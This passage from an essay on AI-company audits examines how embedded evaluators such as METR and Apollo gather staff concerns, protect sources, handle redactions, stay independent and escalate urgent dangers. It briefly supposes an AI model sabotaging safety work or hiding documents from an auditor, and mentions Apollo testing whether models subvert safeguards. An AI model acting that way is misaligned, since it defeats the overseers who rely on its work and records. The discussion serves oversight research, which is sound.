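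Some records are less affected when staff become guarded. Staff can easily stop writing candid messages, but it is hard for them to train a model without leaving computing records, or to fix a fault in shared code without leaving a history of the change. An auditor who expects staff to become guarded should rely more on records produced by the work, and use interviews to ask about the opinions people no longer write down. Promising not to quote private messages in the report may also help.

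Auditors can also track how much people write. If a team that used to post 300 messages a week about safety tests posts 40 after the audit begins, auditors have reason to ask whether the discussion moved elsewhere. But the team may just have finished its tests.

### More than anyone can read

A large AI company produces far more text than an auditor can read. At ten seconds each, a million messages would take one person almost 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. AI makes this volume much more manageable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis.

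Searching for rare problems still produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the million messages mention a faulty test, and an AI search finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The auditor gets 18 useful messages and about 10,000 useless ones. Reading them all would take about 28 hours, which is feasible, but fewer than one in 500 would be useful. The auditor could narrow the search by first asking staff which weeks and teams to look at and what nicknames the test had.

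The two messages that the search missed are harder to find, because they are among about 990,000 that it didn't flag and random sampling would almost certainly miss them too. An auditor can estimate how much a search misses by adding, say, 50 invented messages about faulty tests to a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. The invented messages have to resemble what a nervous engineer would write, which might be "can we talk about the May thing offline?" rather than "the test was faulty".

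Secret records may have to stay on the company's own systems, where the only powerful model available to search them may be the company's own. There is no public evidence that a company has tampered with a model to hide documents from an auditor. But an auditor who is checking whether that model might sabotage safety work should not rely on it alone for the search. Another developer's model, running on the same secured computers, would be a useful check if both companies allowed it.

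## What happens to a concern after an auditor has heard it?

After an engineer tells an auditor about a faulty safety test, the auditor still has to understand the concern, confirm it, and get someone in authority to act on it. Workers at BP's Texas City refinery and on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon told outsiders about dangerous conditions, but both sites kept running until they exploded.

Staff have less reason to raise a concern if they expect that it won't lead to action. The earlier decision rule compares the expected benefit of speaking with the expected harm, and "being heard" in that rule covers several steps. Suppose an engineer sees an 80% chance that the auditor will record the concern correctly, a 50% chance that the auditor can then confirm and use it, and a 75% chance that the company will act on the result. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%. If a fix is worth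 100 points and the engineer sees a 40% chance of a harm worth 60, the expected benefit is 30 points and the expected harm is 24, so the engineer speaks. If a clause in the audit contract lowers the chance that the auditor can confirm and use the concern to 35%, the expected benefit falls to 21 points and the engineer says nothing.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

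Under the older terms, Anthropic could block a METR review completely. Those terms still applied when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. They state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But an employee deciding whether to speak can't know that the company won't use its veto, so giving up the veto helps even if Anthropic would never have used it.

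Evaluators with employee-like access can presumably message an engineer directly, without a manager arranging the meeting. It is unclear whether METR may keep the engineer's name from Anthropic, or what it may do if the engineer describes an urgent danger. METR sorts non-public information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The system mainly guards against leaks about unreleased models, but METR could protect an interviewee's name in the same way.

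Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish, so employees would benefit from checking which evaluator they are talking to.

### Approved staff and attestations at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors" in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

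Apollo's terms are the most informative about interviews. Six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's safeguards. They can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI therefore learns that an unapproved engineer wants to talk before Apollo learns why. Few engineers would approach Apollo lightly so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. An approved list does at least make clear who may talk, and unclear rules were one of those researchers' complaints. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

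Apollo also faces limits on what it can do with an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its rule: it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two days during a training run. There are then three possible outcomes:

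- Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records and publishes it.
- OpenAI confirms the gap in a formal statement, and Apollo publishes that.
- OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo finds no record. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

The rule has some merit, because a remark over coffee may be wrong and a formal statement commits the company, as METR's assurance checklist did. But OpenAI will also learn from a request for an attestation that somebody has talked about the monitor, and there may be only a few people who could have done so. As with requests for logs, Apollo could hide the source by asking about several matters at once.

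The rule also makes some kinds of concern easier to publish than others. A switched-off monitor probably leaves a record, but an objection that a researcher voiced in a meeting and a manager dismissed probably doesn't, so Apollo could publish the objection only with OpenAI's help.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives a fuller list of terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings. The summary doesn't mention interviews with staff.

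| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Can staff speak privately? | Unclear | Only approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved first | Not mentioned |
| Does the company learn who spoke? | Unclear | Yes, if an unapproved employee makes contact; otherwise unclear | Not mentioned |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information; attestation rule for what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
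| Route for an urgent concern | Unclear | Unclear | Can go to the board committee, but the route is mainly for disputes about access and redactions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo used that right within weeks, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. If Meinke is right, the attestation rule becomes more restrictive, because Apollo can't independently confirm what an engineer says about a training stage it can't examine.

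### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

METR has described how findings from an assessment get left out of the published report. For its Frontier Risk Report, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

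METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and explains why:

- Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had seen an unflattering private report and left, readers would not have known.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
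- METR set a relatively high bar for which redactions it would contest, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.

Leaving out a weak, irrelevant claim is normally good editing. But an engineer's uncorroborated remark about a skipped test would often fit METR's description, since the auditor can't yet defend it and it may have little to do with the report's topic. Staff who know this might reasonably wonder whether such a remark is worth making. An auditor could reassure them by following up these remarks even when they won't appear in the report, and by publishing how many it followed up.

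METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public. It is unusually open about these compromises, so readers can judge how much less weight to give the report.

### Evidence behind a redaction

Anthropic redacted much more from METR's November assessment of the company's pace of research, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing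 the confidential information.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival would learn a lot from details of how the company trains models faster. However, a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassment. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI forbids redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but most embarrassing facts about an unreleased model are also confidential.

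Ajeya Cotra (2026), giving her own views and not METR's, thinks outsiders need to see the evidence itself. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies is premature. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means, but an AI auditor's opinion is much harder to interpret without the evidence behind it.

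The company can still address a redacted concern, since it has read the full version, but redaction removes outside pressure to do so. Transluce's arrangement partly makes up for this, because the board committee sees everything. Redaction can also help the engineer who spoke, if it removes a detail that only three people knew.

### Who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an outside firm measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could therefore expect to lose the client.

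The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 plants, and randomly chose about half for a different system. It ran for two years and changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their pay no longer came from the plant.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These are called back-checks.
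4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The more honest audits also led plants to pollute less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters.

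The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each would achieve alone. Auditors of AI companies are also more likely to soften a sentence or drop an awkward question than to invent results, and these subtler changes are harder to detect. Repeating an interview is a weaker check than measuring a chimney again, because two interviews with the same researcher may differ for innocent reasons. The closest equivalent to a back-check would be for a second auditor to repeat some interviews and retest some findings.

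Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants used to. The six signatories could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign auditors at random from a qualified list. So few organisations can do this work that the same auditor would soon return to the same company, but it would have less need to please that company to stay in business.

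Paying auditors centrally would not stop them depending on companies for access. Transluce works at OpenAI unpaid, but it still has to ask OpenAI for any further access. METR lists access and tokens among the things companies have provided. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR was lenient about some redactions because of its working relationships. Fixing this would require an enforceable right of access, so that a company couldn't shut out an auditor whose last report it disliked.

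### Bank examiners as a precedent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That precedent is not entirely reassuring. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how its supervision had failed before the financial crisis.

Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." This deference made supervisors less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. They needed the banks' cooperation to get information, and some thought they would lose it if they pushed too hard.

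Concerns also got lost inside the New York Fed. Beim described a culture in which staff feared speaking up and sought consensus before acting, so colleagues could weaken an examiner's finding considerably before it reached the bank. An AI auditor can have the same problem. If a junior evaluator hears a serious concern and their director thinks it will annoy the company, the auditor may never report it. It would help if the junior evaluator could record a dissent that the director can't delete.

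The review is limited as evidence because it relied on interviews with staff after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered. It also had no comparison group of examiners who worked from outside the banks.

New York Fed examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank couldn't send them away. If even they became deferential, evaluators who need the company's permission to be there should be at greater risk of it. But bank examiners' findings are normally secret, whereas METR publishes reports that outsiders can criticise. That gives its evaluators some reason to resist the company's view, since their reputation is at stake, provided that the redactions leave readers enough information to judge the work.

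### Is METR too close to the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

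Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, though they could still have friends there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

METR's published findings are probably the best evidence that it has stayed independent of Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. It also judged it plausible that the company had already crossed a safety threshold, though Anthropic's public report suggested otherwise. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have kept quiet about both. These examples show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but they don't show that it always does, because readers can't see any findings that it softened or never pursued.

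Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's new access. The lack of a veto addresses part of the objection about authority, but Anthropic could presumably still end the arrangement. The objection about social ties is harder to address, because the people who best understand how these companies train models have often worked at one or know people who do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise matters alongside access. A team could keep its well-connected experts for the technical work and send someone without those ties to the sensitive interviews. It would be better to let employees choose, since some may prefer to talk to an old friend.

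Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its ties to OpenAI are commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. An engineer might reasonably treat Goodfire as a supplier and raise any concerns about management with someone else.

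### Routes for urgent concerns

If an auditor learns on Tuesday that a model due for release on Friday has failed a test, they can't wait for the final report to raise the problem. At BP's Whiting refinery, consultants told managers about a dangerous fault immediately, and the company corrected it. That worked because the managers wanted to fix the fault, so an auditor also needs to know what to do when managers don't want to act.

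US securities law gives financial auditors a route of this kind. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act has to make sure the company's audit committee knows about it. If the act is material and the company doesn't deal with it in time, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must tell the Commission directly by the end of the next business day.

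An AI company and its auditor could agree on something similar by contract:

1. The auditor tells a named executive about the danger the same day, without naming the source.
2. If the company hasn't answered within three days, or before the release if that is sooner, the auditor goes to the board's safety committee.
3. If the danger remains a week later, the auditor may tell a regulator, and the company promises in advance not to treat this as a breach of confidentiality.

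California's SB 53 provides a channel for the last step by requiring the state to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and a skipped test would usually not qualify.

Financial auditors have rarely reported clients to the US Securities and Exchange Commission under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. The US General Accounting Office counted 29 such reports between 1996 and May 2003. The threat of a report may have made companies fix problems earlier, or auditors may have disliked reporting their clients, but the count alone doesn't show which.

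Urgent disclosure can conflict with a promise of confidentiality. If only two engineers know about a failed test and the auditor reports it, executives will suspect both of them. Before the interview, the auditor should explain which dangers it would have to report. Afterwards, it should agree with the engineer on the wording of any report.

Aviation has managed both confidentiality and speed for decades. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots and others send in reports with their names attached, and NASA's analysts can phone them with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details and alert whoever can fix a hazard. NASA says it has received more than two million reports without ever revealing who sent one. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly, which no AI auditor can do. NASA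 doesn't regulate the airlines or depend on them for access, which is probably part of why people trust it.

### Telling staff what happened

People who hear nothing after raising a concern may conclude that nobody acted. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 773 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in South Australia about reporting incidents, and both groups named lack of feedback as the greatest deterrent. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't prove that feedback would have led to more reports, but it fits the evidence that people stay quiet when they think speaking up is futile.

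An auditor can't safely email an engineer to say that the company has fixed the test they mentioned, but a notice to all staff is safer. In it, the auditor might say that they heard 23 concerns, confirmed nine, passed four to the board and found that the company had fixed six. The auditor should also explain why some concerns led to no action, since an engineer whose concern was mistaken may otherwise assume that the auditor suppressed it. NASA similarly publishes a regular newsletter that retells reports without names.

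If a company has the right to redact findings from the public report, staff need some other way to learn that the auditor raised them. The contract could let the auditor send staff a fuller version of the report, although a document that goes to thousands of employees is likely to leak.

### Checking for retaliation months later

A company can keep its promise not to retaliate during the audit and break it later. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2017 survey of US employees, 72% of those who said they had suffered retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report. Slower forms, such as a missed promotion, are harder to connect to a report and may be missing from that figure. A sensible schedule would be to contact interviewees after a month and again after the next pay review.

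Auditors usually interview too few people to tell whether interviewees fare worse afterwards than their colleagues, though this comparison sounds more objective than asking them. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year, an auditor who interviewed 15 people should expect one or two of them to leave within a year. Even four departures could be a coincidence, since at that rate there is about a 6% chance that four or more would leave. The auditor would also have to request records for the whole company and pick out the interviewees privately, because a request for 15 personnel files would reveal who had been interviewed.

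So the auditor mostly has to ask people. The questions should cover smaller harms, such as being left out of meetings or moved to a duller project, because Boeing's staff described these harms and many employees fear them most. There is little direct evidence on whether such checks prevent retaliation, but they would at least give the auditor something to tell future interviewees who are nervous.

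The auditor may no longer be working with the company when a follow-up call is due. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so both could end before the next pay review. A contract that covers follow-up would need to let the auditor contact staff after its access to the company's systems ends, and to specify whom the auditor can tell if an interviewee reports that things have gone badly.
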